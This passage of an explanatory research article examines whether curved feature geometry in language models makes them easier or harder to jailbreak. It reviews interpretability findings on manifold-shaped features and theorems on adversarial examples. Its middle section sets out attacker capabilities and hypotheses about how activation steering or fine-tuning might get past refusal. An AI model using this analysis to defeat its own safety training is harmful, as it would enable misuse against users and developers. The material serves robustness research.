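# Curved feature geometry and the vulnerability of aligned language models to attack

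## What do "curved feature geometry" and "attack surface" mean?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and concepts such as a weekday, a colour or a harmful request appear as patterns in those numbers. When a pattern forms a curve or a curved surface instead of a straight line, researchers call this curved feature geometry. A model's attack surface is, roughly, everything about it that lets an outsider push it into behaviour its developers trained it to avoid. Asking whether curved geometry makes the attack surface larger or smaller connects two fields that developed mostly separately. Interpretability tries to work out what a network's internal numbers represent, and the study of adversarial examples deals with inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong.

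### Activations, features and the circle of weekdays

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pass each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's state at a given token is a vector, or list of numbers. This vector has 2,048 numbers in Llama-3.2-1B, one of Meta's small open models, and more in larger models. It is called an activation, and it can be treated as a single point in a space called activation space.

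A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in this space, such as the text's language, its topic, or whether the user wants help with something harmful. In the simplest case, called a linear encoding, the feature has one fixed direction, and how far the activation extends along that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. The older form of the linear representation hypothesis holds that every feature is encoded this way and that an activation is the sum of a few such directions.

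Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found a counterexample, now the standard example, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They applied a sparse autoencoder to the open models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. They grouped entries that point in similar directions and examined what each group reconstructed on its own. One group placed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order. A line would have put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. Intervention experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use the circle when they do arithmetic with weekdays.

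Engels and colleagues call such a circle linear in the sense that it lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension. If a linear encoding means one fixed direction, the circle is a curved encoding. The broader term "nonlinear encoding" also includes cones of directions and directions that depend on the input.

Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, propose a local test to distinguish straight features from curved ones. The tangent space at a point on a curve or surface is the flat space that touches it there, made up of the directions in which one can move without immediately leaving the curve or surface. If a feature is stored along a ray from the origin, the vector to any point on the ray lies in the tangent space at that point. On a circle centred on the origin, the vector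 to a point is perpendicular to the tangent, so its projection onto the tangent is zero. Mackey and colleagues tested this on a toy network with a 16-dimensional activation space and two tasks. One was addition modulo 53, which such networks perform using circles, and the other was reconstructing a sparse list of eight numbers, which needs only straight directions. Keeping only the tangent part of each activation left the reconstruction nearly intact but reduced the addition to chance. Keeping only the perpendicular part preserved the addition but badly damaged the reconstruction. In a full-sized language model the split is only approximate, because the vector to a point on a curve that isn't a circle centred on the origin can have a tangent component.

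Weekdays are not a lone curiosity. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports curved arrangements for several concepts that vary continuously, colour and temperature among them. ("Manifold" is the mathematician's word for a curve, surface or higher-dimensional set that looks flat from close enough.)

### Intrinsic dimension, and why a model would bend anything

The intrinsic dimension of a set is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within it. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021), a paper on neural recordings, uses a ring as its example. One angle fixes any point on the ring, so its intrinsic dimension is one, however much the ring twists. Its embedding dimension is the number of dimensions the twisted ring takes up.

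In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to keep track of how many characters have appeared since the last line break. Although this count is a single number, the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance.

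Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, argue that the extra dimensions make more functions of a value available to the next layer. Linear operations carry much of the information between layers. If a value $z$ lies along a simple arc, a linear read-out can recover $z$. If it traces a curve whose coordinates are proportional to $1, z, z^2, \dots, z^p$, a linear read-out can recover any polynomial in $z$ up to degree $p$. Gurnee and colleagues add that 150 positions on a single ray would either crowd together or need vectors of very different lengths, whereas a curled-up curve keeps them apart at similar lengths.

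A linear probe can work well on a curved encoding. A linear regression on Haiku's activations predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the counts lie on a curve. So a successful linear probe is weak evidence that the encoding is straight, including when the probe finds a direction for harmfulness or refusal.

It is also uncertain whether a fitted curve describes the model's activations between the data points. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a smooth loop through the seven weekday averages in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved activations along the loop to change the model's behaviour, which is called steering, its answers passed smoothly from one day to the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered at layer 2 instead of layer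 28 and found that the output changed little near each weekday and rapidly in between. They also found nothing stored in the gaps. Moving halfway towards the neighbouring day shifted the hour that the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction off the ring shifted it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues do not dispute the circular layout, but they argue that it consists of seven separate states and that the arcs joining them come from the fitting. Weekdays are discrete, so colour might well behave differently, but the result shows that a path along a fitted curve can pass through regions where natural activations never occur.

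### Curved inside, or only bent in space

Mathematicians distinguish extrinsic from intrinsic curvature. Extrinsic curvature is how a set bends in the space around it; *A Geometric Perspective on Autoencoders* (2023) defines it through how fast the tangent space turns as one moves along the set. Intrinsic curvature is what one could detect by measuring distances only within the set.

A bent wire has extrinsic curvature but no intrinsic curvature, because bending it doesn't change lengths measured along it. The same is true of a sheet of paper rolled into a tube. A sphere of radius $R$ has both kinds. Its intrinsic curvature is $1/R^2$ everywhere, which is why every flat map of the Earth distorts some distances.

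A feature with a single coordinate, such as the weekday, the year or the character count, therefore has no intrinsic curvature, and "curved" can only refer to how it bends in activation space. This kind of curvature probably matters more to an attacker, because it makes the arc, measured along the set, longer than the chord, measured straight through the surrounding space. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) gives the relation for short distances as $t^2 \approx r^2 - \tfrac{1}{12}\kappa r^4$, where $t$ is the chord, $r$ the arc and $\kappa$ a measure of the bending ($1/R^2$ for a circle of radius $R$). The two distances are almost equal for nearby points, but between opposite points of a circle the arc is $\pi R$ and the chord only $2R$.

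### Four objects that can be curved

"Curvature" in this literature refers to at least four different things, and a result about one of them doesn't automatically carry over to another.

The set of natural inputs can be curved. Photographs, for example, are a small fraction of all possible pixel grids, and the set they form need not be flat. *Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Data Publication* (2025) measures the curvature of the data set itself and distinguishes this from earlier work, which mostly concerned decision boundaries or the space of network parameters. The idea applies more loosely to text, because tokens are discrete and no smooth path connects one sentence to another.

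The set of activations that encodes a feature can bend, as with the weekday circle. This is what "curved feature geometry" properly means.

A decision boundary is the set of points where a model switches from one output to another, and it can be curved. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) define it for an image classifier as the set of inputs $x$ where $f_i(x) = f_j(x)$, meaning the scores for the correct class $i$ and a wrong class $j$ are equal. They count curvature as positive where the boundary bends towards the example and negative where it bends away. For an aligned language model, the boundary of most interest is the one between refusing and answering.

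Finally, the map from inputs to activations can add or remove curvature. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations*, measure this with video. They treat the change from one frame to the next as a vector, compute the angle between successive changes, and average the angles over the clip, once for the raw pixels and once for the network's activations. Image-recognition networks with ordinary training generally made the paths of natural videos more curved than they were in pixels. Networks with adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data, produced straighter paths than their ordinary counterparts, and in most cases straighter than the pixels. The map from activations to output can also bend, and *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) examines that kind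 of curvature.

Haiku's line-breaking shows that a model can encode a feature along a tight curve and still have a flat decision boundary. Early in the network, the character count curls tightly through six dimensions. Near the end of the computation, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in perpendicular subspaces with only moderate curvature. Whether the word fits depends on the difference between the two, and a flat plane separates the cases where it fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, that plane predicts line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

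### Refusal, jailbreaks and four measures of attack surface

Developers first train a language model to predict text, mostly from the internet, which gives it some abilities they would prefer it not to use. They then train it further on example answers and human preferences, in part so that it declines harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input or internal change that makes the model answer a request it was trained to refuse. Geometrically, a jailbreak either moves the model's state across the boundary between refusing and answering or moves the boundary itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists jailbreaking under "misuse enablement" in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning.

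In computer security, NIST's glossary defines an *attack surface* as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. By that definition, a chatbot with one text box has a very small attack surface, even though the box accepts more strings than anyone could test. Four measurable quantities are more informative.

1. The smallest successful change: the distance from an ordinary input or activation to the nearest point where the attack works.
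2. The share of directions or inputs that succeed.
3. Universality: whether one and the same change works on many inputs.
4. Transfer: whether a change that someone developed on one model works on others.

Paiton and colleagues measured the first two for image classifiers. For each of 100 small photographs, they searched for the shortest change that crosses the boundary, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for dozens of directions. They also sampled random directions in between. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, so the boundary is close across a large subspace and the nearest crossing point isn't isolated. For jailbreaks, the second measure is usually the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden answer.

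Distance is harder to define for text. NIST describes a case in which a chatbot catches a forbidden word in plain English but misses the same word drawn as a picture made of keyboard characters. The drawing changes many characters without changing the meaning. Activation space at least has an ordinary notion of length.

Universality matters because an attacker can find one change and reuse it on many inputs. For images, researchers have built small perturbations that cause errors when added to most pictures. Transfer matters because an attacker can experiment freely on an open model and then try the result on a closed one. NIST cites work that attributes transfer to overlap between the boundaries different models learn. A model may do well on one of the four measures and badly on another. For example, if each input had its own weak spot, the smallest successful change could be tiny while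 universality was zero.

### What the attacker can reach

An attacker who controls only the prompt can type text or plant it in a document the model will read. This attacker can produce exactly the activations that some string of tokens leads to.

An attacker who can alter activations runs the model and edits its internal state partway through, for instance by adding a vector at some layer. The edit can move the state anywhere in activation space, including to points that no input text would produce. The attacker normally needs the weights on their own machine to do this. NIST's list of attacker capabilities has no separate entry for altering activations.

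An attacker who can alter the weights retrains the model, either from openly released weights or through a public fine-tuning service. Retraining can shift the boundary and reshape the map, so the original geometry constrains this attacker less.

An attacker may know every weight in a model but control only its prompt. Much of the geometric evidence comes from experiments in which researchers edit activations directly, so it applies to prompt attacks only if some text can produce similar activations.

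### Two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that curvature opens shortcuts past refusal. Natural activations lie on or near a curved set, and training shapes the model's behaviour there. A straight line between two points of the set leaves it and passes through regions where training did not ensure that refusal still works. When Wurgaft and colleagues steered in a straight line between weekdays, probability jumped between non-adjacent days and sometimes went to unrelated words. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 long lists of random numbers with a fixed average and found that the model encodes the average along a curve. Pushing its state straight from an average of 300 towards 700 brought the predictions to 500 along the way, but with far too wide a spread. Following the curve kept the spread closer to the correct width. Mackey and colleagues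 give a theoretical reason for concern by proving that, under mild conditions, a network's response to steps off the set can change while its normal outputs stay the same. They also trained a small add-on that erased concepts from an interpretability read-out in this way.

The second hypothesis is that curvature leaves attackers without a single direction to exploit. If a feature is encoded linearly, one vector switches it on or off for every input, so a single refusal direction would be a universal attack. When the encoding is curved, the useful direction depends on the starting point. On an evenly spaced circle of weekdays, for example, the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday point in nearly opposite directions. Sarfati and colleagues found the same effect in their number task, where a probe that could tell an average of 300 from one of 350 got worse the further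 along the curve they applied it. They conclude that no single global direction captures the feature. An attacker would need to find a new direction for each input or know the shape of the curve.

Both arguments have gaps. Leaving the natural set may just make the model produce nonsense, which wouldn't answer the harmful request, and an attacker with only a prompt may be unable to leave it. The other argument is weaker if refusal is involved, because refusal is closer to a yes-or-no choice than to a quantity, and a crude direction might change that choice even where it couldn't set a number accurately. One direction can also work well on a curved feature, as the 0.985 for Haiku's character count shows. The supporting experiments concern weekdays and averages, which nobody has trained a model to protect.

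The two hypotheses could also both be true. The first predicts that the smallest change needed for a successful attack gets smaller as encodings become more curved. The second is mainly about universality, and perhaps transfer. A model with curved encodings could be easy to break on any one request but hard to break on all of them with the same method.

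## Does high dimension alone make adversarial examples unavoidable?

Both hypotheses assume that the shape of a model's encodings matters to an attacker. Several groups argued in 2018 that it might not. In a space with enough dimensions, nearly every point is close to any region of reasonable size, an effect called concentration of measure. Nearly every input would therefore be close to one the classifier gets wrong, whatever the shape of its decision boundary. The theorems are correct, but they require data that are spread out through the space, and photographs are not spread out in this way.

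### From half a sphere to nearly all of it

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) give a short version of the argument in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*. The data are points on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in $n$-dimensional space, and a classifier divides that surface into one region per class. They consider a class $c$ whose region covers at most half of the surface. A point of class $c$ has an adversarial example if the classifier assigns a different class to some point within distance $\epsilon$ of it, measured along the surface.

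Let $A$ be the set of points the classifier does not label $c$, which covers at least half of the sphere. The expanded set consists of $A$ and every point within $\epsilon$ of it. If a point of class $c$ lies in the expanded set, either the classifier already mislabels it or a step of at most $\epsilon$ can move it into $A$. Only points of class $c$ outside the expanded set are safe, so the more of the sphere that set covers, the less room there is for safe points.

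An isoperimetric inequality, which goes back to Paul Lévy, gives the worst case for the attacker. Any set that covers at least half of the sphere grows by expansion to at least the size that an exact half sphere would reach. A ragged or curved boundary therefore can't help the defender, and the boundary's shape drops out of the argument. The expanded half sphere covers a share of at least

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{n-1}{2}\,\epsilon^2\right),$$

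where the constant $\sqrt{\pi/8}$ is about 0.627.

Take $\epsilon = 0.05$, which is about three degrees of arc. In 10 dimensions the exponential is 0.989 and the formula gives 0.38. That is less than the half we started with, so the inequality holds but tells us nothing. In 4,096 dimensions, the number of pixels in a 64 × 64 greyscale image, the exponential falls to 0.006 and the formula gives 0.996. The guarantee is loose in low dimensions, as a comparison with the actual share shows:

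| Dimensions $n$ | Guaranteed share, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | Actual share for a half sphere |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 4,096 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

This happens because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies in a narrow band around its equator. In $n$ dimensions, a thin slice parallel to the equator and at angle $\theta$ from it has a size proportional to $(\cos\theta)^{n-2}$. At 0.05 radians, a slice is 0.99 times the size of the one at the equator in 10 dimensions, but only 0.006 times in 4,096 dimensions. The same is true of any other equator, so a half sphere only has to grow across the band at its edge to cover almost the whole sphere.

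Real classes don't spread evenly, and the theorem allows for this with a factor $V_c$, the peak density of class $c$ divided by the density of an even spread. The safe points of the class can hold at most $V_c$ times the share of the sphere they occupy. A random point of class $c$ is therefore either misclassified or open to attack with probability at least

$$1-V_c\,\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{n-1}{2}\,\epsilon^2\right).$$

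For an even spread, $V_c = 1$, which gives 0.996 again. Most of the dispute over these theorems is about how large $V_c$ gets. In 4,096 dimensions, with steps of 0.05, the guarantee fails once $V_c$ reaches about 270. With steps of 0.1, it holds until $V_c$ passes a billion, though that limit is easier to exceed than it sounds in this many dimensions.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

In that argument, the expanding set is large from the start. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) expand only the set of points a classifier gets wrong, which can be tiny. Their paper is titled *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, but others usually cite it as *Adversarial Spheres*. They built a task in which each data point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which. A rule that measures the point's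 distance from the centre would never fail.

The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units each (a ReLU unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero). After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors by starting at a random data point and repeatedly moving it in the direction that most increased the network's loss, rescaling it to its original length after each step to keep it on its sphere. From random starting points on the inner sphere, the nearest error found was 0.18 away on average. For comparison, the two closest points in a random sample of 10,000 were 1.25 apart.

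These errors lay on the data manifold itself, at points as likely to occur as any other on the sphere. The popular explanation that adversarial examples lie off the manifold therefore can't account for them.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that such closeness follows from the error rate. If a classifier errs on a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

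$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a share $\mu$ of a bell curve lies. Gathering all the errors into one round cap achieves this maximum. With 1% errors in 500 dimensions it is about 0.10. With one error in ten million it is about 0.23, so making errors 100,000 times rarer little more than doubles the distance. That explains how a network can pass 20 million random tests and still have an error close to almost every point.

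The network's 0.18 is somewhat below 0.23, so its errors were closer than they had to be. For networks whose error rate was high enough to measure, though, the distance was usually close to the maximum for that error rate. This held for three architectures, from a small quadratic network to an eight-layer one with 29 million parameters. On this task, then, those networks could become much more robust only by becoming more accurate.

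Adversarial examples were still avoidable in 500 dimensions, but ordinary training didn't reliably avoid them. The quadratic network squares the outputs of its single hidden layer and adds them up, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, which can separate the two spheres perfectly. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on an unlimited supply of new points, the ellipsoid ended up entirely between the spheres, leaving no adversarial examples. When they trained it on a million points, it again made no errors on 20 million random tests, but along most of its 500 axes the ellipsoid extended too far or not far enough. They also started one network from a perfect solution. Further training lowered its average loss, but after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again.

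The two theorems also use different definitions of an adversarial example. Gilmer and colleagues count a nearby point only if the classifier is wrong about it, so a perfect classifier has none. Shafahi and colleagues count any nearby point that the classifier puts in a different class from the original, so their theorem covers perfect classifiers too. If two classes each fill half of the sphere, most points lie near the true border between them, and a classifier is right to change its answer when a short step crosses that border. Inevitable adversarial examples are only alarming if the short step leaves the true class unchanged, which requires gaps between the classes.

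### Where curvature enters

A sphere's curvature contributes directly to the result. Mikhael Gromov extended Lévy's result from spheres to other positively curved spaces in the Lévy–Gromov inequality, which uses intrinsic rather than extrinsic curvature.

De Ponti (2017), in *A concentration result on submanifolds of compact positively curved homogeneous spaces*, defines Ricci curvature in terms of sectional curvature. The sectional curvature at a point belongs to a plane spanned by two directions in the space, and on a sphere of radius $R$ it is $1/R^2$ for every plane. The Ricci curvature in a direction $v$ is the sum of the sectional curvatures of the planes that pair $v$ with each of the remaining mutually perpendicular directions. The surface of the unit sphere in $n$-dimensional space has $n-1$ dimensions, so $v$ is paired with $n-2$ other directions. Each pair adds 1 to the sum, so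 the Ricci curvature is $n-2$ and increases by 1 with each extra dimension.

Antonelli (2025), in *Isoperimetric Problems and Lower Bounds on Curvature*, states the theorem for a space $M$ of dimension $d$ whose Ricci curvature is at least $d-1$ everywhere, the value for the unit sphere $\mathbb{S}^d$ of the same dimension. For every share $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$\frac{I_M(t\,|M|)}{|M|}\;\ge\;\frac{I_{\mathbb{S}^d}(t\,|\mathbb{S}^d|)}{|\mathbb{S}^d|}.$$

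Here $|M|$ is the total volume of $M$, and $I_M(v)$ is the smallest boundary that a region of volume $v$ can have. A region in $M$ therefore has at least as much boundary, relative to the size of the whole space, as a round cap with the same share of the sphere. When a region expands, it gains volume at a rate equal to the size of its boundary, so regions in $M$ grow at least as fast as caps do, again relative to the size of the whole space.

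De Ponti gives the consequence that matters for attacks. Suppose the Ricci curvature is at least $K > 0$, and let $T$ be any function on the space that changes by no more than 1 per unit of distance. Then, for some value $m$, $T$ differs from $m$ by more than $\epsilon$ on less than a share $e^{-K\epsilon^2/2}$ of the space. Now let $T$ be the distance to a set that covers at least half of the space. The median of $T$ is zero, so less than $e^{-K\epsilon^2/2}$ of the space lies further than $\epsilon$ from that set. For the sphere, setting $K = n-2$ gives the inequality of Shafahi and colleagues, apart from small differences in the constants. *Sharp and rigid isoperimetric inequalities in metric-measure spaces* (2015) extends the theorem to spaces that need not be smooth.

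None of this applies to a feature that a model stores along a curve. A curve has only one direction at each point and no second direction to pair it with, so the sum that defines Ricci curvature has no terms and $K$ can't be positive. *Gromov's Problem* (2016) accordingly states the inequality for spaces of at least two dimensions. The conclusion also fails on a circle. If half of a circle of radius 1 is extended by 0.05 at each end, it covers 51.6% of the circle, whether the circle lies on a sheet of paper or in a 4,096-dimensional activation space. The ring of weekdays and the twisting curve of character counts bend only extrinsically, which doesn't affect Ricci curvature.

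The theorem is hardly stronger for curved surfaces with few dimensions. On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, the expanded half covers 52.5% of the surface. At this step size, a feature would need hundreds of intrinsic dimensions for the theorem to matter much. These figures measure distance along the feature, but an attacker who edits activations can also move straight through the surrounding space. Vulnerability to that kind of attack depends on how the activations as a whole fill the space, which the curvature of one feature doesn't determine.

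Nor does concentration require curvature. Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a solid cube, which is flat, and Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result there. In the form that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give after correcting a misprint, the probability of misclassification or successful attack is at least

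$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is now ordinary straight-line distance and $U_c$ is the peak density of the class. The number of dimensions has dropped out. With $U_c = 1$, a change of length 1 reaches at least 99.3% of the points in a cube of any dimension. The cube itself gets bigger, however. In 4,096 dimensions its diagonal is 64, and a change of length 1, divided equally among the pixels, alters each by 1/64 of its range, or about four grey levels out of 255. Here the effect comes from the independence of the coordinates, because a sum of many independent quantities varies little compared with its full range. Positive curvature is one source of concentration among several.

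### Data that take up almost no room

Shafahi and colleagues themselves show that adding dimensions needn't make a problem harder to defend. They enlarge the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, by replacing each pixel with a block of $b \times b$ identical pixels, which multiplies the number of dimensions by $b^2$. They prove that every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable to changes of length $\epsilon$ if and only if every classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable, with the same probability, to changes of length $b\epsilon$. Each image's length, measured as a vector, also grows by a factor of $b$, so the relative size of the attack stays the same. In the formula, the peak density grows exactly fast enough to cancel the shrinking exponential.

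With ordinary training, classifiers of the enlarged digits were nonetheless much easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this to weak training, because no fundamental limit had changed. With adversarial training, doubling the image's width roughly doubled the change an attacker needed, as the theorem predicts. They then compared 56 × 56 digits, which have 3,136 dimensions, with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072. Both datasets have ten classes, but classifiers of the photographs were far easier to fool. They attributed the difference to photographs varying in many more ways than digits do, which leaves each class less tightly packed.

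Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, note that people recognise objects well despite small changes to an image, so robust classifiers of natural images evidently exist. They conclude that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a set whose volume is exponentially small in the number of dimensions. They call such data "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure is the property that makes attacks easy. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the clearer term "localized".

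In the proof, a classifier protects a point from changes of length $\epsilon$ only if the point lies at least $\epsilon$ from the edge of its class region. In high dimensions, the layer within $\epsilon$ of the edge contains almost all of the region's volume. For example, shrinking a ball in $n$ dimensions from radius 1 to radius $1-\epsilon$ leaves a fraction $(1-\epsilon)^n$ of its volume, which is less than $e^{-n\epsilon}$. For $\epsilon = 0.05$, that bound is 0.61 in 10 dimensions and about $10^{-89}$ in 4,096. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result on how volumes add, extends this to regions of any shape. The protected points, which carry most of the probability of some class, must therefore fit into the tiny volume that remains.

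Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if each class is concentrated in a small-volume set and has little probability within $2\epsilon$ of the other classes' sets. This classifier assigns each class its own set plus a margin of width $\epsilon$. Small volume alone isn't enough, since two classes could occupy the same set.

Their main example is also on the sphere. One class lies within 0.1 of a chosen pole, and its density grows without limit towards that pole. The other class spreads evenly over the rest of the sphere. Because $V_c$ is infinite for the first class, the inequality of Shafahi and colleagues does not guarantee adversarial examples, and a flat cut through the sphere separates the two classes robustly. If the cut is 0.15 from the pole, for instance, no step of 0.05 can take a member of the first class across it. Concentration of measure helps the defender here,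 because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere is close to the equator and so hardly any of the second class lies near the cut.

Pal and colleagues don't contradict the earlier theorems, which assume data with a limited peak density. They show that a robust classifier exists but give no general method for finding one. Similarly, a nearby adversarial example may exist but be too hard for an attacker to compute. Shafahi and colleagues mention that a classifier could also avoid adversarial examples by answering "I don't know" across most of the space, though an attacker could still push good inputs into the region where it gives that answer.

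### Measurements on real images

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated how concentrated real images are. They fixed the share of images a classifier gets wrong, then searched for the set of errors that puts the fewest images within $\epsilon$ of a mistake. The share of images within $\epsilon$ of that set is a lower bound on how often attacks succeed against any classifier with at least that error rate. Searching every possible set is infeasible, so they searched sets built from boxes or balls, and proved that the estimate converges to the true bound as the number of shapes and the number of images increase together.

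On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the best error set found gave a floor of 8.28% on the attack success rate. Attacks succeeded against a leading adversarially trained network of the time in 10.70% of cases, so that network was close to the limit. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 of 255 levels per pixel, the estimated floor was 29.21% and the attack success rate was 52.96%, at similar error rates on unaltered images. The near-match on MNIST depended on how changes were measured. When they were measured by straight-line length, the floor was 2.12% and the attack success rate against the best network was 20%.

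A better error set than the one Mahloujifar and colleagues found could only lower the floor, so apart from sampling error the real gaps are at least this large. Concentration of measure therefore accounts for only part of the vulnerability on CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether training could produce a classifier with errors placed so favorably. Gilmer and colleagues had already seen a similar gap on MNIST. A hypothetical error set containing 1% of the images lay at an average distance of 6.59, while the errors of an ordinary trained network lay at 1.3.

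These data sets contain only very small images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took larger pictures of vegetable seeds, food, and scenes from ten AI image generators, and shrank each to several sizes, which changed the number of dimensions but not the content. They first estimated how much of the cube each class occupies by fitting a box around its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. They write the box's volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. At 32 × 32 pixels in colour, or 3,072 dimensions, the average $\lambda$ for the three collections ranged from 0.80 to 1.28, and at 96 × 96 from 2.27 to 2.91. Even the smallest of these averages gives a volume of about $10^{-1067}$.

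The growth of $\lambda$ with image size may be unreliable. Fitting the boxes required expanding each class to at least 30,000 images with flips, rotations and similar edits, and at 96 × 96 that is barely more than the 27,648 dimensions. With so few images per dimension, the narrowest sides of the box probably come out too short. The 32 × 32 estimates have much less of this problem, and they already make the theorem useless. With $\lambda = 0.80$, the inequality for the cube guarantees anything only once the mean squared change per pixel exceeds about 0.25, or half the full range for a typical pixel. Real attacks need mean squared changes of roughly $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$.

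Image classes therefore meet the condition that Pal and colleagues showed to be necessary for robustness, though the separation condition is hard to check. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested 192 networks, covering four architectures, four defence settings (including no defence) and four image sizes for each collection, and found that networks were easier to fool on larger images. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels, this threshold for the most robust network fell by a factor of about 6 on the food pictures and more than 20 on the generated ones.

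How that compares with the theory depends on whether the change is measured per pixel or by its total length. The number of dimensions grew 39-fold. The threshold per pixel would have stayed the same if the extra pixels had merely repeated the old ones, as in the enlarged digits, and would have fallen 39-fold if the cube theorem had applied with a fixed peak density. The measured drops lie between the two. On the food pictures, the total length of the change increased from about 2.0 to 5.2, but the change became less visible because the images had grown faster.

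An attacker may also want one particular wrong answer rather than just any mistake. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that in the cube this takes only modestly more change to the input. The attacker's target region may be small, but once it has expanded to cover half of the cube, the usual argument applies. For a region that occupies a thousandth of the cube, a first expansion of about 1.5 is enough in any number of dimensions, so the extra change per pixel becomes negligible as the image grows. This theorem also assumes spread-out data, but in their experiments targeted attacks also became easier as images grew, and the extra change needed to force a chosen answer was small and kept shrinking.

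Networks are easier to fool on larger images, but the existing theorems don't explain why. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is how high-dimensional geometry interacts with the data or how the networks are built. The evidence also comes almost entirely from images. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and found that most of them ran experiments only on images and based their proofs on simple synthetic distributions. Text has no pixel values that an attacker can change slightly, and the theorem that jailbreaks of language models are unavoidable depends on its own assumptions.

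## Do attacks work by leaving the thin region where data lie?

The theorems about concentration of measure assume that data fill the space, but natural images occupy almost none of it. Another explanation of adversarial examples is that a network's accuracy on the natural images it was trained on does little to determine its output in the empty space around them. A short step into that space, called an off-manifold perturbation, may therefore change the answer. Researchers have proved that this weakness arises in small networks, and experiments suggest that it matters in larger ones. It depends mainly on how many dimensions the data leave empty, and it occurs even when the data lie on a flat surface.

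### Weights that training never changes

Suppose one corner pixel is black, with value zero, in every training image. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies that pixel by a weight. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights by adding multiples of the training images, so it adds zero to that pixel's weight, which keeps its random initial value. The weight has no effect on natural images, but it does once an attacker brightens the pixel.

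Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a general version. Their network has $m$ hidden neurons and computes

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i\,\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x),$$

where the sign of $N(x)$ gives the class. Inputs have $d$ dimensions, but all the data lie in a flat subspace $P$ that leaves $\ell$ of those dimensions empty. The weights $w_i$ start as random Gaussian values with variance $1/d$, and gradient descent trains them on the logistic loss. The output weights $u_i$ stay fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$. Every update lies in $P$, so the part of each $w_i$ perpendicular to $P$ never changes.

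These leftover parts make the output steep in the empty directions. At any point $x_0$ in $P$, the slope of $N$ perpendicular to $P$ is, with high probability, at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}},$$

where $k$ is the number of neurons active at $x_0$. If half of the neurons are active and half of the dimensions are empty, the slope is at least 0.35, however large the network is.

A steep slope doesn't guarantee that the class changes, so Melamed and colleagues prove that separately. They show that a change of length at most

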